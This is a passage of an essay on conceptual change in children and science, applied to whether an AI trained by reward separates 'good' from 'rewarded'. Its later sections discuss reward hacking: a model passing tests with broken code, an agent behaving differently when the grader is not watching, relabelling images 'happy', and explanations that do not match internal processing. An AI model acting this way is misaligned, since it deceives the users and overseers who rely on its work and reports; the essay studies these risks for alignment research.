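The study had no group that answered the questions twice without doing either experiment, so some children may have changed their answers because the researchers asked again. The children's reasons suggest that most of the change was real. The share who justified their answer about rice with evidence, such as a grain's effect on a sensitive balance, rose from 3% to 33% after the thought experiment and from 0% to 42% after the real one. The effect also extended a little to playdough. Across both groups, the share who said that a tiny piece weighs something rose from 46% to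 58%.

However, the children learned a fact about small things, and few acquired a new concept of weight. The number of children who said that everything made of matter must weigh something barely rose. The experiment also did not show Kuhn's mechanism at work. None of the children remarked that the toppling card contradicted their earlier answer, even when the researchers prompted them to compare their answers. All but four knew that adding zeros gives zero, yet nobody used this to argue that a grain must have weight. Bascandziev and Carey think that children this young may be poor at noticing contradictions, but add that adults doing thought experiments often miss them too.

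A thought experiment can therefore work in at least two ways. It can let people use what they already know about how things behave, as these children did, or it can expose a contradiction in their concepts, as Kuhn described. The first way can change a belief without changing the concept.

### Symbols that come before the concepts

Observation alone may not teach a person who has one concept for two quantities to separate them, because their present concept gives them no way to think about each quantity on its own. Carey proposes that learners get past this through a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping. The learner first acquires a placeholder structure, which is a set of symbols that are related to each other in the right way but have little other meaning. The learner then gives the symbols meaning by using them to model things they already partly understand.

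Carey's main example is counting. Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers up to ten, but when an experimenter asks for any number of toy fish other than one, they grab a handful. It takes them six months or more to learn what "two" means, and more months to learn "three" and "four". According to Carey, children at this stage can notice that the last word they say when counting a small group is always the word for how many things are in it. They connect the next word on the list with a group that has one more thing in it, and generalise this to the rest of the list. They can then think about exactly seven things, which Carey argues they could not do before.

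Marianne Wiser and Carol Smith used the same idea to teach weight and density. Their pupils worked with computer pictures of boxes containing dots. Suppose one picture has 4 boxes with 3 dots in each, and another has 8 boxes with 2 dots in each. The second has more dots in total, 16 against 12, but the first has more dots per box. Children can see both facts at once without knowing anything about density. The teacher then has them treat the number of boxes as an object's size, the total number of dots as its weight, and the number of dots per box as the density of its material. In symbols,

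$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{weight}}{\text{volume}}$$

The picture represents each quantity separately and shows how they are related. By the tests in the previous section, a person with an undifferentiated concept lacks both.

Smith, Snir and Grosslight (1992), in *Using Conceptual Models to Facilitate Conceptual Change*, tested this kind of teaching in two small studies. In the first, 18 sixth graders took eight lessons. In the second, 12 sixth graders and 10 seventh graders took a revised course of 16 lessons. Beforehand, most of the pupils did not consistently distinguish weight from density. The lessons helped some of them separate the two and others consolidate a distinction they had already made, and the longer course seemed to work better. But the researchers call the teaching only moderately effective. It helped most when pupils already had some idea that they needed two quantities,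 much as Carey's experiment with Coke had helped children who could already tell amount from appearance.

The Inquiry Project was a larger attempt, run by the education research organisation TERC with university researchers including Smith and Wiser. They designed science lessons on matter for grades three to five. TERC's *Conceptions of Treatment Students on the Grade 3 Pre-Interview* reports that almost none of the pupils had a concept of density distinct from weight at the start. The third-grade lessons concentrated on materials and weight. Pupils compared how heavy objects felt with the results of a balance scale, which could show them that felt heaviness and weight can differ.

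The researchers compared these pupils with others at the same schools who had ordinary science lessons. TERC's *Comparisons with the Control Students* reports that by the end of fourth grade, 68% of the Inquiry pupils were consistently right on at least one of two difficult density tasks, against 44% of the comparison group. One task used covered cylinders of different sizes. A child could solve it by stacking small cylinders until they matched a larger one in size, then comparing weights. *The Inquiry Project* (Carraher, Doubler and colleagues, 2009) reports that 48.1% of the Inquiry pupils used this method unprompted, against 22.2% of the others. Between the end of third grade and the end of fourth, 40.0% of the Inquiry pupils improved on the task, compared with 19.2% of the comparison group.

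There are reasons for caution about these numbers. The people who designed the lessons also evaluated them, and they did not interview the comparison group at the start of third grade. Neither density task showed a statistically significant difference by itself. But the comparison pupils' third-grade test scores were at least as good as the Inquiry pupils', and their grasp of density did not change significantly during fourth grade. An extra year of age and ordinary science lessons do not seem to be enough to separate weight from density. Two years of lessons designed for that purpose helped, but many children still did not firmly distinguish the two.

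The history of heat also shows that a new instrument does not necessarily provide a new concept. The Florentine Experimenters had thermometers, and Carey recalls that she and Wiser at first took their "degree of heat" to mean temperature. On about the thirtieth reading of the Experimenters' text, Wiser noticed that the thermometer was not in the substance whose changes they were describing. They were measuring a quantity they already believed in, the strength of the source of heat or cold, often by how quickly the thermometer changed. Their thermometers had no fixed points, such as the freezing point of water, and one type had 100 degrees where another had 400.

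### Why general mental abilities matter

Separating two concepts also takes general mental abilities. Someone who notices a contradiction has to keep both claims in mind, resist the easiest answer, and try looking at the problem another way. Psychologists call these abilities working memory, inhibition and set-shifting, and group them as executive function. They improve greatly during childhood.

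Most of the evidence comes from studies of how children understand biology. Children up to about the age of six tend to think that being alive means being active, so they often say that the sun and the wind are alive and that plants are not. Over the next few years they come to think of life as something the body's organs work together to maintain, and of death as the breakdown of those organs. Carey and colleagues describe a study by Zaitchik, Iqbal and Carey in which 79 children aged five to seven answered questions about life, death and the body, and did computer tasks. In one task, they pressed a button on the same side as a heart but on the opposite side from a flower. Children who did better on the computer tasks also had a more advanced understanding of biology, even after the researchers controlled for vocabulary.

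That correlation could arise because children need executive function to learn the new concepts, or because they need it to express what they have already learned. The second reason is certainly part of the explanation, since college students who have to answer quickly make some of the same mistakes as young children, such as saying that moving objects are alive.

Bascandziev, Zaitchik and Carey taught 82 six-year-olds how the organs work together. The two lessons never mentioned the words "alive" or "dead", but they included unrelated facts, such as that crickets have ears on their legs. Children with better executive function gained more in their understanding of biology, but they learned the unrelated facts no faster than the others. Vocabulary predicted who learned those facts. So paying attention in the lessons doesn't fully explain the advantage in biology.

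A study of ten adults with Williams syndrome fits the same pattern. People with this genetic condition have impaired executive function but often speak well and know many facts. These adults knew as much about animals as typical twelve-year-olds, yet none had the understanding of life and death that children typically reach by about six. Both studies support the claim that accumulating facts is different from changing concepts. They are weaker evidence that conceptual change depends on executive function, because the researchers only measured executive function and did not change it. Williams syndrome also has many other effects, and the six-year-olds with better executive function may simply have been better at using what they had learned when they took the final test.

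### The old concept can persist

Andrew Shtulman has collected evidence that the old concept often survives after a split. *Bundles of Contradiction* (Shtulman and Lombrozo, 2016) reports an experiment by Shtulman and Valcarcel in which college-educated adults judged as quickly as they could whether statements were true. Science and everyday intuition agreed on some statements, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", and conflicted on others, such as "the sun revolves around the Earth". The adults were slower and less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten subject areas tested, from astronomy to waves. In a later study, science professors were more accurate than undergraduates on the conflicting statements but no faster.

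Weight and density show a similar effect. Adults take longer to predict which of two objects will sink faster when the answer depends on density than when it depends on size. The old ideas may become more visible late in life. Some healthy elderly people, and many with Alzheimer's disease, say that things like the sun are alive. Carey and colleagues report that the healthy elderly people who did so tended to have weaker executive function, but as a group they answered questions about death and the organs as well as young adults did. They had apparently kept the later theory but become worse at suppressing the earlier answer.

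Shtulman and Lombrozo conclude that people sometimes keep an old concept alongside a new one that we might expect to replace it. They concede that slow answers are only indirect evidence of this. People might instead be keeping some smaller element of thought, or the conflict might lie within a single theory. Either way, someone who has learned a distinction and can explain it may still give the older answer when they have little time to think.

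### What if there was never a single concept?

All these explanations assume that the learner starts with a concept that can split. Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, thinks this is often wrong. In his view, called Knowledge in Pieces, beginners have a great many small intuitive ideas that different situations bring to mind. These ideas are much less coherent than a theory, and beginners learn largely by selecting and reorganising them.

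diSessa and Sherin (1998), in *What changes in conceptual change?*, complain that researchers rarely say what a concept is. They discuss an experiment in which Carey told six-year-olds that dogs and flowers both have something called "golgi" and asked what else has it. The children sometimes included inanimate objects, and she concluded that they lacked the concept of a living thing. diSessa and Sherin ask how we know that even adults have such a concept. Adults can sort living things from other things, but the fact that we have a name for this task does not mean that a single mental structure performs it.

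In *Conceptual Change in a Microcosm* (2017), diSessa adds an example of learning that he thinks the theory view cannot explain. In an hour or two, without instruction, a high school class worked out a correct account of how things at different temperatures come to the same temperature. The students built it from intuitive ideas that he had previously identified in people's thinking about motion. If beginners' ideas about heat formed a rival theory that blocked the correct one, they should not have been so useful. diSessa does not claim that this is common, and another class he studied settled on a wrong account. But even one case can show that difficult learning does not always require years of rebuilding.

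The two sides have also tested how consistent beginners' ideas are. Ioannides and Vosniadou found that children's ideas about force were highly consistent, but diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly ran a near-replication and got very different results. Clark, D'Angelo and Schleigh then applied both teams' scoring methods to data from five countries. Their results agreed with diSessa's, so the evidence, at least on force, favours the view that beginners' knowledge is in pieces.

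Carey's case is stronger in biology. If children's ideas about life form a theory, those ideas should change together, and to a considerable extent they do. Lessons about the organs also improved children's answers about death and about which things are alive. In the study of 82 children, scores on the three topics were much more closely correlated after the lessons than before, though the lessons had covered only the organs. Separate ideas could also change in this way, but the theory view gives a reason to expect it.

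The case of weight and density is harder to settle. Carey would say that the children in Smith and colleagues' mixed group, who judged sometimes by weight and sometimes by heaviness for size, had one concept with two components. diSessa could say that they had two ideas and that the situation determined which one came to mind. Both accounts predict much the same mistakes, but they differ more on what has to happen next. On Carey's account the child has to construct two new concepts, while on diSessa's the child mainly has to learn when to use each idea.

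### What the successful cases have in common

Some conditions for splitting a concept recur whichever account is right. The learner needs a conflict case, such as a heavy piece of aluminium beside a lighter piece of steel. The learner usually also needs a way to represent each quantity separately, as with the boxes and dots, and enough mental capacity to compare the two and hold back the habitual answer. None of these seems to be enough alone. The Florentines had an instrument, the children who drank the Coke had a conflict case, and the adults with Williams syndrome had plenty of facts.

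Learners seem to need part of the distinction already. Both the Coke experiment and the lessons with dots worked best for children who had begun to make it. Supplying more conflict cases may therefore not be enough to separate two concepts, since a learner who sees no difference between them may take each case as an exception or fail to notice it. Bootstrapping partly solves this problem, because a child can learn to use "dots per box" before having any idea of density. But the child may not then apply this measure to steel and aluminium, and after 16 lessons some of the pupils still had not made the distinction.

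## Do children start with one concept for what is good and what is rewarded or commanded?

When one child hits another, the other child cries and an adult usually gets angry, so children can learn about hitting from both the harm it does and the trouble it brings. Because adults train them partly by praise and punishment, children are the closest human comparison for an AI system trained by reward. Some psychologists have argued that a young child's idea of "wrong" amounts to "what gets you into trouble", which would mean that the good and the rewarded begin as one concept and have to split later. Others have argued that children distinguish the two as soon as they are old enough to be interviewed, so the concepts may have been separate from the start.

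### Piaget's cups and Kohlberg's dilemmas

Jean Piaget told children pairs of stories and asked which character was naughtier. In the best-known pair, one boy opens a door on his way to dinner and breaks fifteen cups that he did not know were behind it. Another boy breaks a single cup while trying to sneak some jam. Younger children often said that the first boy was naughtier, because he broke more. Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a textbook chapter, summarises Piaget's 1932 theory that children begin by rigidly accepting the rules of authorities, and later come to see moral rules as something people work out together and can change.

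Lawrence Kohlberg used longer dilemmas, including one in which a man called Heinz steals a drug he cannot afford to save his dying wife. Kohlberg cared more about people's reasons than about whether they approved. Someone who said Heinz should not steal because he would go to prison was at the first stage of moral development, which Lumen Learning's *Moral Development* describes as a selfish desire to avoid punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kohlberg thought that children aged about two and a half to six understand wrong behaviour as little more than behaviour that people typically punish.

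Neither interview is a good test of that claim. The cup stories contrast intention with damage, so they don't test whether children think breaking cups would be wrong if nobody minded. The Heinz story involves a choice between obeying a law and saving a life, and participants must explain their choice in words. Kohlberg's original participants were boys aged 10 to 16. A much younger child who can only talk about prison may have other thoughts about stealing that are harder to express.

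Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, rejected this older view. He called it a "differentiation" model because it holds that young children don't distinguish morality from convention and begin to do so as they get older.

### Would it still be wrong if nobody had forbidden it?

Turiel compared moral transgressions, such as pushing someone off a swing, with conventional ones, such as wearing pajamas to school. Adults forbid both and may punish both. If children thought "wrong" just meant "forbidden", they would have little reason to treat the two differently.

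In his test, researchers ask a child whether the act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it or if someone in charge allowed it, whether it would be wrong in another place, and why it is wrong. They count the judgment as moral if the child thinks the act is wrong everywhere and whatever the authorities say, and as conventional if the child thinks it depends on the authorities and on local practice. The question about rules and authorities matters most here because it creates a conflict case, in which the prohibition is gone but the child has still fallen off the swing.

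In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1978) observed children in ten preschools, classified the events they saw as moral or conventional, and interviewed children who had seen the same events. The children's views matched the researchers' classification in 83% of cases. Judith Smetana published an interview study of preschoolers in 1981, and she and her colleagues reused some of its stories in later work.

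In that later work, *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind* (2012), Smetana, Jambon and colleagues interviewed 70 American children three times over a year. The children, aged 2.4 to 4.3 years at the start, looked at drawings of a child hitting, shoving, teasing or calling someone names, and answered questions about each. The table gives the average share of answers in which the children judged the act not OK.

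| Situation | First interview | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shown in the drawing | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| The teacher didn't see it | 80% | 86% | 92% |
| Nobody had ever told the child it was wrong | 87% | 86% | 90% |
| At home or at another school | 81% | 86% | 87% |
| All the teachers agreed that kids could do it | 69% | 65% | 63% |

The top row is weak evidence that children distinguish what is wrong from what is punished, since a child who thought only of punishment would also say that hitting is not OK. The second row is stronger evidence. An act that no teacher sees will probably go unpunished, yet most answers were still that it is wrong.

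The children judged conventional transgressions differently, so they were not simply saying no to everything. Smetana, Rote and colleagues also followed 70 children of this age for a year in *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children's moral judgments*. At the first interview, the children distinguished moral from conventional transgressions on every measure except deserved punishment, where only the older children did. This fits poorly with Kohlberg's account. If children first understand wrongness as punishment, we would expect them to make the distinction earliest when asked about punishment.

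The last row of the table is more favourable to the older view. About a third of the answers accepted the teachers' permission, and the share did not shrink as the children got older. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, a review, states that three-year-olds consider hitting wrong even if teachers or parents allow it, which fits most of the answers but not this third. Authority also continues to matter to older children. Nobes and Pawson, in *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, told 129 children aged four to nine stories in which either an adult or a child broke or changed a rule. The children were less willing to accept this from a child than from an adult.

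Accepting the teachers' permission may not be a sign of immaturity, though. Smetana's team found that children who better understood other people's beliefs and desires were more likely to accept it six months later. These children may have assumed that teachers who all agreed on something so odd had a reason.

The evidence is thinner for children under three. *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* (2011) describes work by Smetana and Braeges in which toddlers began to make a rudimentary distinction between moral and conventional transgressions during their third year. At first they distinguished them only when judging whether the act would be wrong elsewhere, but by about three and a half they did so on several measures. The earliest sign is ambiguous because adults punish hitting both at home and at preschool, while many conventions apply in only one of them. A toddler who tracked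 only punishment could learn to say that hitting is wrong everywhere.

### If God commanded stealing

For a religious child, God's authority is much greater than a teacher's. Nucci and Turiel (1993), in *God's Word, Religious Rules*, asked 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16 about four moral rules and seven nonmoral rules of their religion. They also asked religious children whether an act such as stealing would be right if God commanded it. The children generally did not think the command was enough to make it right. Kuyel (2012), in *The relationship between religious rules and the moral judgments*, summarises the result as showing that conservative Christians and Jews judged moral issues in terms of justice, rights and welfare, and did not rely solely on religious precepts. *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development* (1997) reports a similar pattern among 51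 Orthodox Jewish adolescents, most of whom thought that typical moral rules applied to everyone and did not depend on God's word.

A child's refusal to approve of stealing would suggest a distinction between what is good and what God commands, even if the child is really refusing to believe that God would command it. To be confident that a good God would not command stealing, the child needs some idea of what is good besides whatever God commands.

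A more serious limitation is that stealing is an easy case. It harms someone, and the child's religion and parents both forbid it, so only the imagined command favors it. These studies are good evidence that years of religious training need not make wrong and forbidden the same idea, but the children were too old to show whether the two ideas were distinct from the start.

### Harmless taboos in Philadelphia and Brazil

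Turiel held that moral judgments concern harm, justice and rights. Richard Shweder and his colleagues challenged this with interviews in Bhubaneswar, India, where Hindu participants considered it a serious moral wrong for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel replied that these participants saw a harm that Americans did not, because they believed the act would keep the father's soul from salvation. Khalidi made the same kind of argument about the boy and the baby worms.

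Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) therefore wrote stories in which nobody seemed to be harmed, and asked participants whether anyone was. In one, a family cooks and eats its dog after it dies in a road accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that people in Recife, a relatively poor city in northern Brazil, were more likely to treat such acts as moral wrongs than people in Philadelphia, with the wealthier Brazilian city of Porto Alegre in between. Social class made a much bigger difference than location, and in all three cities people of lower social class were more likely to judge the acts morally wrong.

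Haidt's team counted a judgment as moral partly by asking whether the person should be "stopped or punished in any way". Turiel's colleagues reject this measure because people punish conventional offences too. The objection matters here because someone who did not distinguish wrong from punishable could still say yes. Haidt's team also asked whether the act would be acceptable as a custom in a foreign country, but not whether it would be wrong if an authority allowed it. In more recent studies, Berniūnas and colleagues asked that question and found that people still treated some acts they considered harmless as moral wrongs.

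So Turiel probably defined morality too narrowly. But this does little to support Kohlberg's view, because people who condemn eating a dog even where it is customary don't equate what is wrong with what local rules forbid.

Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) raise a different problem, which is that the test requires some skill at imagining how things could be otherwise. They found that people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. They speculate that this could explain the class differences in Haidt's study, but they did not compare social classes. Their result shows that people can give the "moral" answer because they have trouble setting aside the rules they know. Some of the youngest children may have called unseen hitting wrong for the same reason.

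### Harmful acts that adults excuse when someone permits them

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, argue that researchers had tested too narrow a range of harmful acts. Even a study of psychopathic murderers had used the sort of misbehaviour that happens in a schoolyard. Kelly's team gave 1,635 adults on the internet short scenarios that included more serious harms, and varied whether an authority had prohibited the act. These are the shares who said the act was OK:

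| Act | When prohibited | When not prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees in a mock interrogation | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing prisoners | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

Distance in time also made a difference. Many participants thought whipping a drunken sailor was acceptable on a ship 300 years ago but not in 2004.

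These results don't show that adults confuse wrong with forbidden. Permission can change the moral facts of a case. If the army openly includes rough treatment in its training, a recruit may know what to expect, and a trainer who does it against orders also breaches trust. Most participants also still condemned four of the six acts after the prohibition was gone. The order of the scenarios affected the answers in all but three cases, and Kelly and colleagues were not sure how to interpret this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, critics have challenged both the methods and the analysis, but a later study by Fessler, Barrett and colleagues found similar departures from Turiel's pattern, and the matter remains open.

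The results do undermine the use of the permission question as a simple test for moral concepts. If 44% of adults accept spanking once the law and the principal allow it, then a four-year-old who accepts shoving once all the teachers allow it may also understand wrongness. Both the adults and the child may think that permission is relevant to whether an act is wrong.

### Do babies already prefer helpers?

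If children had some sense of good behaviour before adults began to discipline them, that would be strong evidence that they start with two concepts. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom seemed to find such a sense in babies. The babies watched a wooden figure with eyes try to climb a hill as one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the researchers offered them the two characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

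A much larger study has failed to reproduce this. In the ManyBabies project, 37 laboratories around the world ran the same experiment, testing more than 1,000 infants in total. About half of those who saw the hill scene chose the helper, as they would by chance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* concludes that the preference is weaker than researchers had thought, develops later, or does not exist. Other experiments may still find early moral preferences, but the hill scene is no longer good evidence for them. The results with three-year-olds do not depend on the hill scene.

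### One concept that split, or two from the start?

By the tests for an undifferentiated concept, most three- and four-year-olds do not have a single concept of "wrong" and "punished". They fairly reliably apply "wrong" without "punished" when they judge hitting that no one sees, and they link wrongness to harm alone when they explain that hitting is wrong "because it hurts". Their mixed answers about permission are a little like those of the children who sorted metal blocks sometimes by weight and sometimes by density, but adults give mixed answers about permission too.

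Children could still start with a single concept at an earlier age, because the interviews do not work with children much younger than two and a half. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* followed children from that age for a year and found that their attitudes to moral and conventional rules developed along distinct paths. This fits the idea that two concepts develop side by side, but a single concept could have split into two before the study began.

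There is better evidence that people distinguish how wrong an act is from how much punishment it deserves. Adults tend to think that a drunk driver who hits a child deserves more punishment than one who hits a tree, even if both did something equally wrong. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) studied how children between four and eight shift from judging by outcomes to judging by intentions, and found that intention began to affect judgments of naughtiness before it affected judgments of punishment. They see this as a reorganisation of the children's moral concepts, and not just an improvement in understanding other people's minds. If so, children's answers to Piaget's cup stories did reflect a conceptual change, though not quite the one he described. Deserved punishment is itself a moral idea, so a child who links it closely to wrongness need not think that an act is wrong only if someone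 actually punishes it.

### What a learner with only reward would lack

Turiel explains the early separation by proposing that children learn about harm and convention from different experiences. A child who sees another child pushed off a swing can relate that child's pain to their own past pain, and conclude that pushing is wrong without being told by an adult. This account leaves a lot unexplained, including how the child gets from "this hurts" to "people ought not to do this". Royzman, Leeman and Baron suggest that people have an innate prohibition on harming others, which would explain that step, but this is more a proposal than a finding.

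A learner trained by reward alone would have neither of these. It might represent the other child's crying if that helped it predict reward. But nothing would mark unseen pushing as bad, just as nothing would mark lies that a grader misses. On Turiel's reading, such a learner would have only one of the two concepts, and training it longer on the same reward would not supply the other.

The older view, that children start with a single concept of the good and the rewarded, is hardly more encouraging. On this view, children split the concept with the help of conflict cases, such as a harm that goes unpunished or a punishment that seems unfair. They can learn from these cases because they can see or feel that something is bad apart from the punishment. For a learner with only reward, an unpunished harm is another success. It could learn fine distinctions about when the grader is watching without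 forming a concept of harm as bad.

On either reading, children are a poor model for a system that learns only from reward, and a somewhat better one for language models, which also learn from human text. A person who can distinguish moral from conventional transgressions may still not act on that distinction. James Blair (1995) reported that ten psychopathic offenders responded to both kinds of transgression in the same way, which suggested that they could not tell the two apart. But Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tested 109 offenders with a version of the task that made it harder to give answers just to look good, and total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Some of these offenders could apparently tell that an act would be wrong even if nobody had forbidden it, yet they had committed serious crimes.

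## When a value concept splits, which part goes on guiding action?

After Joseph Black separated heat from temperature, physicists kept both. The two concepts describe different quantities, so a physicist never has to choose between them. Unlike heat or temperature, a value concept also guides choices. A model that can distinguish working code from code that passes its tests can still use both ideas to describe and predict things. But if it finds a way to pass the tests with broken code, it has to choose whether to submit that code.

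"Good" and "rewarded" can separate in a system's knowledge, meaning that it represents them differently, or in its motivation, meaning that one of them consistently determines its choices when they conflict. A model could have the first separation without the second if it distinguished the two concepts but acted sometimes on one and sometimes on the other. The CoinRun agent was closer to the reverse. It consistently ran to the wall and ignored the coin, but nothing suggests that it had ever compared the two.

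The history of the concept of heat is only about knowledge, so we can't use it to predict which of the concepts that a value concept splits into will guide action. But philosophers of science have studied the related question of what an old concept referred to before it split. If a model's original concept had referred to the good all along, we might hope that the model would keep pursuing the good after the split.

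### What did Newton mean by "mass"?

Special relativity has two quantities that could be called mass. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, thinks this is too obvious to need arguing, though many physicists now keep the word for only one of them. Rest mass, $m_0$, is the same however fast a body moves. Relativistic mass, $m$, grows with the body's speed $v$:

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For an airliner the two differ by less than one part in a trillion. For a particle moving at 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25% larger.

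Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and also that its mass does not depend on its motion. In relativity, only relativistic mass fits the first belief and only rest mass fits the second. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that there is therefore no fact about which of the two Newton's word "mass" stood for, and that it partially denoted each.

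Newton's statements can still be true on this view. Frost-Arnold and Beebe state Field's rule in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*. A sentence is true if it is true on every reading of the confused word, false if it is false on every reading, and otherwise neither. "A truck has more mass than a bicycle" is true, because at ordinary speeds it holds on both readings of "mass". "Mass does not depend on motion" is neither true nor false. The claim that one quantity fits both of Newton's beliefs is false, since each reading makes one of the beliefs false.

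Suppose the earlier model, whose training tasks never separated working code from code that passed the tests, has one concept for all the successful programs. Every judgment it made in training comes out the same whether we read the concept as "works" or as "passes". Field's rule doesn't settle whether the concept applies to a new program that passes without working. There may be no fact about whether the model meant working code, and a closer look at the training record would not supply one.

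*Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds* (2014) contrasts Field's account with Christina McLeish's, which counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one reading. By her rule, the broken program that passes and a working program that fails both count as good.

### Can causes settle it?

Frost-Arnold and Beebe describe a man called Fred who buys an ant colony and gives the name "Charley" to what he thinks is its only big ant. In fact, there are two. Frost-Arnold points out in *Free Logic* that if Fred only ever saw one of them, it would be reasonable to say that "Charley" referred to that one. So perhaps we should ask whether the good or the reward did more to produce the model's concept.

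The philosopher Michael Friedman suggests three guides for deciding what an old scientific term referred to. We can look for the candidate that makes a plausible share of the old statements true, the one that caused the phenomena the theory explained, or the one that people's instruments measured. Friedman applies these guides to "simultaneous" in Newtonian physics and finds that they agree fairly well.

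The guides agree less well about the programming model. Truth doesn't settle which reading is right, because both make the same training judgments correct. Causes seem to favour reward, since the algorithm adjusted the network according to the score and would have made the same adjustments if the tests had been measuring something else. The model usually cannot see its score while it is writing, so what it detects must be something in the task or the code. That could be a sign of working code or of something irrelevant, such as tidy formatting. Giving one guide more weight than the others would be our own decision.

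*How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* (Rivat, 2025) proposes a newer test for terms in physics: a term refers if we can specify what it refers to under the conditions where its theory is accurate. This is a sensible way to count Newton's terms as referring at low speeds. It doesn't help here, because "works" and "passes" are both easy to specify within the training tasks.

### Kitcher and phlogiston

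Philip Kitcher proposed that what a word refers to depends on the speaker's dominant intention each time they use it. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. In fact, as *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* explains, burning things give off no such substance, and they absorb oxygen. Joseph Priestley made oxygen and called it "dephlogisticated air". On Kitcher's account, Priestley referred to oxygen when he used the phrase for the gas he had collected and breathed, but to nothing when he used it to mean air with the phlogiston taken out.

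On Kitcher's proposal, the same concept in a model might stand for code that works when the model is dealing with a user's bug, and for code that passes the tests when it is reading the test file. Children in the weight and density experiments behaved a bit like this when an earlier task affected how they judged heaviness. But Frost-Arnold and Beebe describe two problems with the proposal. The first is that speakers often have no dominant intention, as Stathis Psillos and McLeish argue. It is even less clear that a neural network has one. The second is that the proposal makes ordinary reasoning go wrong. Fred, who mistakes two ants for a single ant called Charley, sees one eat a grape and the other eat a raisin, and concludes that Charley ate both. On Kitcher's account each observation is true, but the conclusion is false because neither ant ate both foods.

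Frost-Arnold and Beebe also told Fred's story to 214 undergraduates. Of those who understood that there were two ants, 82% said that "Charley is an ant" was true. Some of them then learned that one big ant was eating and the other was not, and judged the sentence "Charley is eating now". About 21% called it true, 33% both true and false, 19% neither, and 27% couldn't tell. Most accepted a sentence using the confused name when it was true of both ants, but they were divided when it was true of only one.

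I take the indeterminacy seriously, but it matters less for AI than it might seem. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) accepts that some central terms of phlogiston theory referred to real things, but still concludes that reference is not the key to understanding what the theory got right. Similarly, even if there were a fact about what a value concept meant in training, it would not make the model act on the same thing later, because the model's behaviour depends on how the network works after the split.

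### Concepts that break when a world model improves

Stuart Armstrong, whom Daniel Filan interviewed in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, starts from the moment of the split. People and machines build goals out of concepts, and those concepts can stop working when their picture of the world changes. Armstrong calls this model splintering. Sometimes the old concept has one obvious heir. A car painted a new colour is still a car, and energy survived relativity in a recognisable form. Temperature has two heirs. One is a quantity in physics, the rate at which a system's energy $E$ changes with its entropy $S$ (roughly, its disorder):

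$$T = \frac{\partial E}{\partial S}$$

The other is felt warmth, which is a matter for neuroscience.

This split differs from Black's, and it shows where the conflict over values comes from. Descendant concepts compete once somebody has to use them as a goal. A textbook can cover both physical temperature and felt warmth without conflict, but someone heating an office must decide whether to keep the air at 20 degrees or to keep the staff feeling warm, and on a draughty day these require different settings.

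Armstrong's example for AI is a system that earns reward for images labelled "happy". In training, the happy images show smiling faces and also have the word "happy" written on them. The system then learns to change the writing, and can put "happy" on a face that isn't smiling. Its old goal could now continue in at least two ways, as seeking smiling faces or as seeking the word "happy". Armstrong's company has worked on getting systems to generate several candidate rewards when this happens.

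Armstrong thinks that dividing a concept into exactly two parts reflects a human judgment about which features matter. Suppose a program learns to distinguish pictures of two stacked zeros from pictures of two stacked 1s. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the program could equally well use the upper left curve of either zero, or hundreds of other details. If it later sees a zero above a 1, the useful division is between top and bottom, but if it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, a different division is useful. Likewise, a value concept could have coincided in training with confident wording or short answers, as well as with what was good and what was rewarded. How it splits depends partly on what the system encounters next.

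The intended value may also split. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives the example of a system trained to be transparent, which at first means explaining its reasoning clearly. Once the system can produce clear, convincing explanations that don't match its internal processing, clarity and faithfulness are different things, and the developers may not have had to choose between them before.

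There may be no correct choice between the parts. Armstrong denies that human values have a "true essence". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, likewise doubts that there is always a single right way to extend a moral concept, for instance to medical experiments on pigs, although people still care how it is done. But he adds that it takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everyone or lie about its motives. He also thinks hard cases at the edge of a concept often matter less, except for manipulation, where the line is hard to draw and a mistake could be disastrous.

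### Reward need not become the goal

In the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner argued against assuming that an agent trained by reward will come to want reward. Reward only scales the update that strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those computations need not be about reward.

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory. A shard is a computation that becomes active in certain situations and pushes behaviour in a particular direction. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, gives the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The sugar sets off a built-in reward circuit, which strengthens the computations that were active shortly before, such as reaching for a bright red disc. The circuit is crude, so it strengthens many computations that tend to precede sugar. The baby ends up with a collection of drives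 towards lollipops and things associated with them.

As the shards become more sophisticated, they can also protect themselves. Udell imagines someone who turns down a place at a top law school because they fear life there would reward their selfish side. If reward were the person's goal, they would have no reason to decline the place.

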